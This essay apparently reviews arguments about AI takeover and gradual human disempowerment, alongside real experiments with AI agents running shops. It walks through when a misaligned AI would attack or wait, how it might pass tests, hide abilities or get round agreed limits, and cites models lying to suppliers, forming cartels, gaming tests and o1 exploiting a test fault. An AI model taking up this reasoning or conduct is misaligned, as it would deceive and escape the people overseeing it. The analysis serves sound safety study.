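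These thresholds compare attacking now with trading forever, but the AI could also trade this year and attack next year. If its chance of success is 80% now and it expects 95% next year, waiting raises the value of an attack from 7 to 9.25. It should then wait even though it has already passed the threshold, unless it thinks people might detect or replace it first. One reader of Carlsmith's framework expects AIs in this position to choose plans that "look benign" while giving them an advantage.

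### Getting richer could change the answer either way

Wealth would probably improve the AI's chance of taking over, but it would also make peace more valuable to the AI. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that as a takeover gets easier, the AI may also have less to gain from seizing control instead of compromising.

If an AI cared only about its share of the world's wealth, and would lose all of it in a failed takeover, it should attempt one when its chance of success is higher than the share it already owns. An AI that owned 10% should try at any chance above 10%, while one that owned 90% would need a chance above 90%.

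The AI's choice depends on whether its share of wealth or its chance of seizing control grows faster. Suppose it starts with a 10% share and a 5% chance, and some years later its chance has risen to 60%. It should attack if its share has grown to 30%, but keep trading if its share has grown to 70%. Damage from the fighting would raise the chance of success needed to justify an attack. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, an AI that owned more than 80% would end up with less by attacking, even if it were certain to win.

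This example favours peace because it assumes that the AI wants wealth and that its wealth is safe. An AI that mainly wanted to avoid being switched off might not be satisfied with 90% of the world's wealth if the owners of the other 10% could still vote to switch it off. So neither side can claim that growing wealth by itself makes an AI more peaceful or more dangerous.

### Wages too low to live on

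Peace would also be worth less to the AI if people had little to sell. Comparative advantage, the principle that a faster worker can gain from hiring a slower one, implies that there can be some wage at which an AI would hire people, but that wage might be too low to live on.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Suppose for simplicity that a worker needs nothing else and makes ten machine parts a day. If an AI could make 1,000 parts with the same 2.4 kilowatt-hours, ten parts would cost it 0.024 kilowatt-hours. It would pay the worker no more than that, which is a hundredth of what the worker needs to stay alive. (The sum would come out differently if the AI were short of something people don't need, such as chips.)

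Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that gains from trade would not protect people from such an AI. In his example, the countries of Freedonia and Sylvania both make hot dogs and buns. Freedonia is better at making both, but trading with Sylvania still cuts the work it needs to do from 26 hours to 25. The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land. If Freedonia could save two hours by using that land itself, it would do better to drive them out, as long as that took less than an hour's work. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses once there were cars, because a horse's work wasn't always worth its hay.

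*The benevolence of the butcher* (2023) explains why machines have made workers richer so far. A machine might multiply a worker's output by a thousand, but it produced nothing without the worker, so factory owners still needed workers, who could strike for better pay. If machines could do all the work, a strike would gain workers nothing because nobody would need their labour. The essay warns of a future in which some 10,000 people own all the AIs and trade only with one another. AIs that owned themselves would have just as little reason to hire people.

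People who lived on what they owned would depend instead on the AIs leaving their property alone.

### The price of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky disagrees with optimists who expect AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He imagines superintelligent AIs surrounding the Sun with collectors to capture all its light. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce their energy by about half a billionth. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

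You could try to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77 instead, but even if he would enjoy it that much, he won't pay $77 when he can get one for less elsewhere. A common reply, which is true, is that billionaires pay workers far more than $77 all the time because trade is usually cheaper than theft. But those workers have something to sell that the billionaire can't easily get for less, and people might no longer have anything like that to sell to an AI.

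The optimists could also use the tiny fraction to make a better argument than the one Yudkowsky attacks. If taking Earth's sunlight carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, the AIs would lose more on average from the risk than they would gain from the sunlight. His argument is strongest for AIs that no longer face any such risk. AIs that hadn't yet left Earth would face more risk but also have more to gain, because Earth's land and power stations would make up much of what they could reach.

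Yudkowsky also doubts that AIs would be content with few resources. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program that, because of a fault, hadn't started. The model found a second fault in the testing system and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the secret o1 was looking for. This is good evidence that training can make AIs persistent in ways their developers don't expect, but much weaker evidence that they will want ever more resources, since o1 was doing the task its testers had set.

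### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect a takeover often say that AIs won't trade with us for the same reason we don't trade with ants. Guive Assadi, who argues for AI property rights on his blog, responds to this argument in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan. Assadi also works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. Following Katja Grace, he says that ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. We don't hire them because we can't explain the offer to them, whereas AIs can talk to us.

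Filan replied that AIs might learn to cooperate in ways that people can't understand, just as ants can't understand a company. Assadi answered that someone selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand how Amazon works either, yet Amazon doesn't take the ice cream. Filan then said that pigs in some sense understand that they don't want to die, but people kill them anyway. Assadi responded that animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing animals, and that most people have never considered that future AIs might treat them the way people treat pigs, whereas every AI will know that more capable AIs are coming.

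Assadi is right that communication makes a big difference, but it only makes trade possible and doesn't ensure that trade lasts. If ants could talk, we would hire them to clean pipes until somebody built a cheaper robot. The ice-cream seller is also safer alongside Amazon than people would be among powerful AIs, because Amazon has to answer to courts and police that it doesn't control.

Human history has examples for both sides. Assadi recalls that the Mongols considered killing the Chinese and turning their land into pasture, until the official Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead. He accepts that the British settlement of Tasmania came closest to the total seizure that people fear from AI. But he notes that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan thought the gap between AIs and people would eventually be as large.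 Assadi hopes that by then AIs and people will have long lived under the same property law.

### Could AIs agree to rob people?

An AI that couldn't seize control alone might manage it with help from other AIs. Carlsmith says AIs might work together because they want the same thing, or because they make a deal that serves each one's separate goal. Copies of a single model are more likely to share a goal, but each copy might want power for itself, as clones of a very selfish person would. Partners with different goals would have to divide whatever they took, so a takeover would be worth less to each of them. People could also make plotting harder by monitoring messages between AIs.

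Assadi's original post argued that AIs would leave people's property alone for fear of being robbed next. Filan also objected that AIs could agree to take property only from owners who were no longer useful. Assadi replied that most AIs would eventually become obsolete too, and would want to keep their savings when they did.

Filan then imagined a group of AIs so capable that nothing would ever replace them, doing 60% of all work while weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi suggested that if the strongest AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might go on strike for fear of being next. Filan pointed out that the strongest could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck their computers first, and that there might always be simple jobs for which small, cheap AIs are best. People, no longer useful themselves, would be protected only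 while the strongest AIs needed the weaker ones.

A single theft might also set off others. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of robbing people. If 200 such AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would do it is about 63%. Assadi granted that the others would then have less reason to hold back, but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the whole system. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that if an AI with secure legal rights quietly prepared a takeover, other AIs could match its speed and intelligence and stop it.

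Policing would have to be effective to stop misaligned AIs from taking over. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes a case in which aligned AIs give some of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything unless they are punished. If the aligned AIs give away 10%, the misaligned ones will grow faster and eventually take over the population unless punishment takes more than 10% of their resources on average. If the penalty is half of an AI's resources, the police would need to catch more than one in five. The police would also need a reason to refuse a share of whatever the misaligned AIs seized.

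Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at roughly 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. His main worry is a single AI that quickly outgrows everyone else, though a well-coordinated society of AIs could be just as dangerous.

### Telling a patient trader from a peaceful one

Assadi thinks it would be fairly easy to train today's AIs to hand their wages over to their developers. He asked Filan whether this would become very difficult once AIs could do tasks that take a person ten hours. Filan thought tasks that take a person six months were a likelier point, but didn't want to commit to a prediction, partly because an AI that handed over its wages might be "playing the long game". "But surely there should be some observation," Assadi said. Handing over wages can't settle whether an AI would seize control later, because an AI that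 was waiting to do so might hand them over too.

People could easily test an AI by leaving money where it could apparently steal it without getting caught. An AI that took the money would reveal that it steals, but one that was trading only until it could seize control would leave it, because a small theft isn't worth risking a much larger prize. The most informative test would be a chance to take over the world with no risk of failure, but that would be very hard to fake, especially to an AI that is more capable than its testers.

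The AI's purchases could reveal more about its plans. An AI waiting to seize control might overpay for power stations and chip factories that can run without people. But an AI that intended to keep trading might do the same because it was worried about strikes or blackouts.

A better approach is to ask the AI to accept limits that would barely hinder a peaceful trader, such as leaving its electricity supply under human control. An AI that planned to attack would give up much more by agreeing. It might still agree to avoid suspicion, then look for a way around the limit. People still wouldn't know which kind of AI they had, but an attack would be less likely to succeed while the limit held.

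*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests offering future resources to a scheming AI that its developer has already withdrawn from use, if it points out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research. Such an AI has few other ways to advance its goals, and people could check what it told them. But both sides have to gain, and the promise has to be credible. The post treats these conditions as roughly multiplying together, so failing to meet just one can prevent a deal. An AI that still expected to seize control would have much less reason to accept.

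Even an aligned AI might hide its abilities. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models people who can't tell whether a capable AI is aligned, and who would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable because the risk is too great. Suppose staying in operation is worth 10 to the AI, hiding its abilities reduces its payoff by 1, and people have a 50% chance of detecting the deception. An honest AI gets nothing, because people shut it down, while one that hides its abilities gets 4 on average. An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide as a misaligned one, because it also values the good it could do by staying in operation. Catching an AI pretending to be weaker than it is would therefore not prove that it was planning a takeover.

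Better evidence might come from inside the AI. Filan points out that developers can record everything an AI learned from and examine all of its neurons, which nobody can do with a human business partner. But he says the methods for making sense of those neurons aren't yet as good as he would like.

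## How people could lose control with no seizure at all

People could lose control without any AI deciding to seize it. Companies, governments and individuals might each gradually hand more work to AI because it was cheaper or better, until people could no longer change course. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improves slowly and no AI seeks power, and that it could end in human extinction.

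### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. They think a less visible reason matters more: these institutions can't function without people. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and you can pay for it because somebody wants your work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century.

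Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights, and that it helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. But this need has never protected people reliably. Stalin's government depended on the peasants' grain and still let millions of them starve.

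AI could remove the need for people in all these roles because, unlike earlier machines, it might eventually do the whole job. In a model by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), computers can do all valuable work, and labour's share of income falls toward zero as computing power grows. Wages stay above zero in the model, approaching the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

People could lose control even if hardly anyone wanted that to happen. Suppose two shipping companies use equally good AIs, but one has a manager approve every contract. If approval takes a day and the other company answers in a second, the careful company will lose business until it drops the rule. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for people but not for AIs. And once students expect AI to take over a job, fewer will train for it, so employers will depend on AI sooner. People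 might get little warning from their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI can do everything.

People could lose control in this way even if Hayek's argument is right, because nobody would have to plan the economy. Companies would keep trading, and prices would keep adjusting to scattered knowledge. But prices reflect what people want only to the extent that people have money to spend, and AIs would hold more and more of the useful knowledge.

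### Rich without a say, or poor as well

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, or get richer, from shares or government payments, but have less and less influence over the economy. Most of the economy might go into building data centres for calculations that no person asked for or understands. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs while the economy booms by the usual measures. AIs might outbid them for land and energy, and companies might stop making necessities for people once they became too small a market. Entertainment could still be plentiful, since making it would mostly take cheap computing.

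Kulveit and colleagues compare the governments of such a world with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but goes too far in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most Saudis and Omanis don't, but they have little say over who governs them, so their countries better illustrate relative disempowerment. Oil money doesn't always have this effect, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work, and a government with very capable AI might not need anyone to work.

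*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a review of the argument, puts less weight on taxes than on people's ability to withhold their work. That ability seems more important, because people who pay little tax have it too. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a historical reason for concern. Motors replaced physical labour, but electric communication made mental work more useful, so large organisations employed more educated people, which may have helped democracy spread. AI could replace those workers and leave fewer people in control of larger organisations.

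### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can harm one another through the same channels they use to restrain one another, so people may not be able to rely on a healthy government to rein in the economy, or on voters to rein in the government. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and their influence would grow with their profits.

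Replacing lost wages could also weaken people's political power. If AI took most people's jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would be less poor, but the government would no longer depend on them, and officials could threaten to stop the payments people relied on.

Culture matters here because it shapes what people want from companies and governments. Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, and beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities. If AIs wrote, spread and read most of what was published, an idea could keep spreading while harming people. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because people who come to accept AI will vote for looser rules, which will lead to more AI. The paper also states as fact that recommendation algorithms have shifted elections, but cites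 only a 2014 book chapter for this.

The change could begin well before AIs work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first have to compete with teams of people and AIs. If teams that leave the judgment to their AI work faster than teams that don't, more and more work will drift from what people value, even though a person still signs off on it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this account makes things worse and that nobody in it resists seriously. People act on what they expect, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank, so serious conflict over AI could break out long before AI can do what people fear. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. Even so, Jedlička's objection makes a gradual loss of control without serious conflict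 seem less likely. Resistance would be most likely to succeed early on, while employers still need workers.

### Christiano's automated companies

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), but there the AIs have the wrong aims. AI is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. It can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether he should. A company told to maximise profit might serve its customers well at first, and later find that manipulating them and capturing its regulators pays better. Police could improve their figures by suppressing complaints. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they tried to use the profits to change something, their advisers would only convince them that they had succeeded. People would fix some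 of these problems as they noticed them, until the fixes became too complicated for them to design.

Christiano also worried that training would produce some AIs that seek influence. They would do well in training because that is a good way to get influence, and developers who favoured harmless-seeming AIs would only teach them to seem harmless. At first such an AI would make money for its owners and give sensible advice. Now and then one would fail badly, and an automated company might "just take the money and run". Eventually so much would depend on AI that people couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking AIs would then have no more reason to behave, and a war or cyberattack might set off the collapse. Or there might be no visible collapse, and military leaders would one day give an order and find that nothing happened.

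This second part ends in something close to a seizure, though no single AI has to plan it. Kulveit and colleagues assume less, arguing that people as a whole could lose influence even if each AI did what its owner wanted.

Small failures of the first kind are already common. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely take unintended shortcuts to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code or playing down problems. But people caught these cases, so they are weak evidence that people will lose the ability to correct AIs.

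### Do cleverer agents cost their employers more?

Robin Hanson thought Christiano's fear conflicted with a large body of economic research on agents, meaning people hired to act for others. When an employer can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn extra, which economists call agency rents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson pointed out that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents in their models and still find modest rents and losses. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom, and suspected the child would do better with cleverer ones. If AIs became twice as useful and their rents doubled too, people would still be better off.

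Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later asked Christiano whether the scenario required enormous rents. Christiano said it didn't, and compared AI to a rising China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. AIs could earn ordinary rents, save them, and end up with more influence over the future than people have. Research on agents measures how much an agent can extract from a job, but not what the agent does with the money.

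Made-up numbers show how modest rents could add up. Suppose AIs manage all of people's wealth, which earns 10% a year. The AIs keep one percentage point for themselves and people spend four, so people's wealth grows by 5% a year. If the AIs spend nothing and also earn 10% on what they keep, they will own more than people do after 39 years. People will by then be almost seven times as rich as when they started. (This assumes that AIs can own property and that nobody taxes them.)

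Carlier and Tom Davidson also doubted that the research covers the right cases. In most models, the employer knows every action the agent could take, and courts will enforce the contract. They found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an AI that is rewarded for cutting carbon dioxide and does it with a chemical reaction that kills everyone. Garrett said this would be easy to model, since the employer only has to be unaware of that option, and that economists may have neglected such cases because the result is so obvious. But AIs are easy to copy, and competition between them could keep their rents low.

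Hanson is probably right that employing a cleverer agent isn't generally a worse deal. But a young monarch has relatives and courts that can remove a bad adviser, and people might have no equivalent against AIs. Hanson separately accepted that AIs might earn more than people, save their earnings and eventually control most capital. That is close to what Christiano fears, so much of the dispute is about who would own the wealth that AI creates.

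### Would owning capital protect people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that human wages would disappear, but he expects people to own the income that AIs generate. He argues that AIs without wages would earn income for their owners. If AIs did earn wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The interviewer Rob Wiblin raised much the same point with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors.

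On this view, a small group of people would become extremely powerful, because most people own little capital. Tom Davidson thinks it is much less likely that everyone would lose power. The few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and a group that small should be able to agree to stop. He guesses that, if developers solve alignment, total disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

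Capital protects people only if they own the right capital. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong start. A family with 1% of a country's wealth would have only 0.1% if the economy grew tenfold through new companies in which the family held no shares. Tom Davidson replied that AIs could find good investments for people, but a commenter on his post pointed out that the law may not let people make those investments. In 2025, most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI.

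Kulveit replies more broadly that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), he criticises economists, including Daron Acemoglu and Philip Trammell, for modelling a world transformed by AI while implicitly assuming that much of today's world stays the same. Property often amounts to a row in a database kept by a state or company, and communist and colonial governments have shown how easily those in power can override it. Economists also tend to assume that people know what they want and that only people consume. But a much more capable AI might be able to change what an adult wants just by explaining things, as parents can with a five-year-old. AIs that own capital and spend it on their own goals would also be consumers.

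Kulveit adds that an analysis resting on ten such assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, would hold in only 0.6% of possible worlds. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent. Secure property, working courts and effective taxes would probably survive or fail together, and if all ten assumptions held or failed together, the analysis would hold in 60% of worlds. It is still a fair criticism of anyone who relies on capital income to protect people without explaining who would protect the capital.

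Tom Davidson asked why this should worry us more than it does now, since property and taxes already depend entirely on the state. One answer is that states now enforce people's property rights partly because they need those people to work, and AI would remove that need. Guive's argument suggests another source of protection, because AIs with property of their own would want to keep property law intact. But people can't easily have that protection and also keep all the income from capital, because AIs would need to own property to have a stake in the law, and their wealth could then outgrow everyone else's.

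Kulveit thinks AIs that do what their developers want wouldn't solve the problem either. If a government's AIs served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they no longer made. If the AIs served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Kulveit compares the first case with Britain, which still collects taxes in the king's name although the king has little say over them. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament had Charles I beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. The comparison shows that a ruler can keep a title without the power, but it is poor evidence that people would lose power without noticing.

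Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* that giving every person an aligned AI adviser would help less than it seems. Companies and states would have AIs too, and could afford better ones. A large company can already hire better lawyers than you can, but they're still human, and you might outwit them. A cheap AI would have much less chance against one with a hundred times its computing power. The company's AIs could work closely together, while the AIs of a million citizens would have to reconcile a million sets of wishes. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

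### What a misaligned AI would add

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a misaligned AI, and it wouldn't give power to any particular AI. If thousands of AIs ran companies for different owners, people could lose their influence without any one AI controlling all of them. An AI with its own goal would still have to outcompete the others or win them over to take control, but people would already have given AIs much of the money and authority that a takeover requires.

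A misaligned AI could push many ordinary decisions in the same direction. Suppose an AI manages an investor's money and advises her to give up the right to overrule it, because waiting for her approval costs her 1% a year. An honest AI might say the same and be right. But a misaligned AI could give this advice to thousands of investors, then lobby against any law that restored the right. Misaligned AIs would also undermine Tom Davidson's main reassurance, because people can't count on AI advisers to warn them if the advisers want the process to continue.

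A loss of control without a seizure would be hard to recognize, because ordinary companies also make money, automate work and lobby against regulation. Christiano expected the forces taking control from people to look much like corporate lobbying at first. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that experiments could probably expose AIs that simply want reward, at least early on, but that AIs seeking influence are harder to spot. If developers train away the reward-seeking they notice, they could end up with AIs that seek influence undetected.

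Competition would limit how much an AI could secretly take. A fund manager that diverted 2% of its clients' money each year would show lower returns than an honest rival, so clients could leave. Competition wouldn't help if every available AI did the same. When Tom Davidson tries to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines people who can compete only by using superintelligent AIs that give them a tiny benefit and divert over 99% of the value to what the AIs want. He finds this coherent but unlikely, partly because AIs might not stay slightly misaligned for long. They would either be aligned enough to help researchers fix their remaining flaws or misaligned enough to sabotage the research, and sabotage would bring back the danger of a deliberate takeover.

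Measuring how much people still decide could reveal that their influence was shrinking, but not whether any AI intended it. Intent would matter most if people tried to reverse course. Companies might lobby hard against a new tax or a limit on what AIs can own, but most would comply once it became law. A misaligned AI would look for a way around the law, perhaps through the institutions people had asked it to run.

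## What AI agents can now earn, sign and hire

To gain control through markets, an AI would need money, contracts that other people honour and workers who do what it asks. Since 2025, several companies have given AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) real shops, bank accounts and staff. These agents can set up a business fairly well, but most lose money running it. They also work in somebody else's name and with somebody else's money.

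### Earning

The best-known experiment is *Project Vend*, in which the AI company Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office, beginning with a small fridge. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a startup that tests the safety of AI agents. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid going bankrupt, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

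A second phase went much better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers and a constant view of what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Claudius expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

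Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which both give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. When Claudius asked to go easy on a customer, Seymour agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic noticed that they shared many blind spots. An AI that staffed a company with copies of itself could have this problem on a larger scale.

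Claudius's profits also depended on customers not trying to exploit it. Anthropic admits that its employees had grown tired of pestering the agent for deals. When the company let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A seller that gives in to anyone persistent enough couldn't keep a fortune for long.

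Simulations make it easier to compare models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, finds suppliers online and haggles with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, $15,515, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The cheaper GPT-6 Sol made $14,428. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made $11,182, more than the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which made $9,235. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's score. The best scores have been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would take almost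 five more years to reach $63,000, though progress may not stay this steady.

Andon Labs also looked at how the models made their money. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or had clearly made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched the invented price. The lie was a form of elicitation, because it got the supplier to reveal how low it would go. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it hadn't been charged for. When Andon Labs had models compete at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games.

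These models had instructions to maximise their bank balance and knew that nothing else would count. Their lies are good evidence that some models will cheat strangers for an assigned goal, but not that they want money for purposes of their own. Cheating wasn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied.

In the simulation, a year of GPT-6 Sol's services costs $104, which its sales easily cover. Real businesses have been much harder for agents to run. Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of almost everything except making and serving the coffee. Mona did well at the paperwork. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

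But Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to stop selling sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited memory, since it forgets old orders once they drop out of the text it can process. By May, the café had made about $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of its $21,000 budget, according to *The barista is human* (Associated Press, 2026). Much of the spending may have been one-off setup costs, but the café didn't recover afterwards. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that it made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the café's takings.

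Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has had similar trouble. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000 and was told to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural. By September it had $60,000 left. A reporter who visited had to order a drink from Luna by telephone, though a human assistant was standing at the counter. Luna misheard "Olipop", the drink's name, as "lollipop" and said the shop didn't sell them.

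Andon Labs has also tested AIs on businesses without rent or wages, which would weigh on any small shop. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three of the newest models each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. After 77 hours, all fifteen had lost money. One business sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it had spent so little.

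Few human founders would make a profit in their first three days either. The test is a better measure of whether the models could find customers quickly, and mostly they couldn't. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the same difficulty. The company gave an agent a working iPhone app, a bank account and 24 hours. The agent improved the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users, earned no revenue and lost $447.

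This pattern fits Kirzner's view that the hard part of business is noticing what people would pay for. But it only weakly supports the claim that AI can't learn to notice this. Poor memory explains some of the failures, and plenty of shops run by people also sell things nobody wants.

Shopkeeping may also be a poor test of what AI could earn. AI companies already make far more by selling their models' work than any of these shops did, but the companies keep the money. The newest models also can't yet fully replace staff at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Still, an AI that wanted money would probably earn more by writing software than by selling books and candles, though it would need a way to receive the payments itself.

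### Signing and owning

Andon Labs, not Luna, signed the three-year lease on the San Francisco shop. If the rent stops, the landlord can sue Andon Labs but not Luna, because the law doesn't treat an AI as a person who can own property or owe money. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property rights would change this, but no country has adopted it.

An AI agent can still make a contract that binds the person or company using it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. If a café's agent orders 600 rolls when the café needed 60, the bakery can generally hold the café's owner to the order, much as if an employee had placed it. The owner might be able to avoid the contract if the bakery knew the order was a mistake.

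Companies have tried to avoid responsibility for what their software tells people. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay.

The law is less settled about what an AI knew or intended. In 2017, a trading program in Singapore sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate because of a fault on an exchange, and the exchange cancelled the trades. If the seller had known that the buyers were making a mistake, the contracts might have been void, but no person had been watching. Singapore's highest court decided in 2020 that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's, and it upheld the contracts. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it would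 work less well for an agent like Claudius, whose builders could not have foreseen each offer it would make.

An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such deals. If they had gone ahead, the companies behind the shop would have been legally responsible.

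This way of assigning responsibility assumes that there is a person or company behind the agent. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law may let someone set up a company with nobody behind it. The method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners the law calls members. It has four steps:

1. A person founds an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular AI decides.
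3. The founder transfers the AI, and any money it will need, to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

Although the AI still isn't a legal person, the company is, so it could own a warehouse, borrow money and sue people while the AI made all its decisions. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against treating AI as a person, but those laws don't obviously prevent this arrangement, because it works without anyone treating the AI as a person.

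Many state laws dissolve an LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern argues that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, think courts would refuse to read the law in a way its drafters never intended. Bayern also suggested founding two LLCs that own each other, so that each still has a member after the human founder leaves. A judge might well reject either arrangement, particularly if the company had harmed somebody and there was no person to hold responsible.

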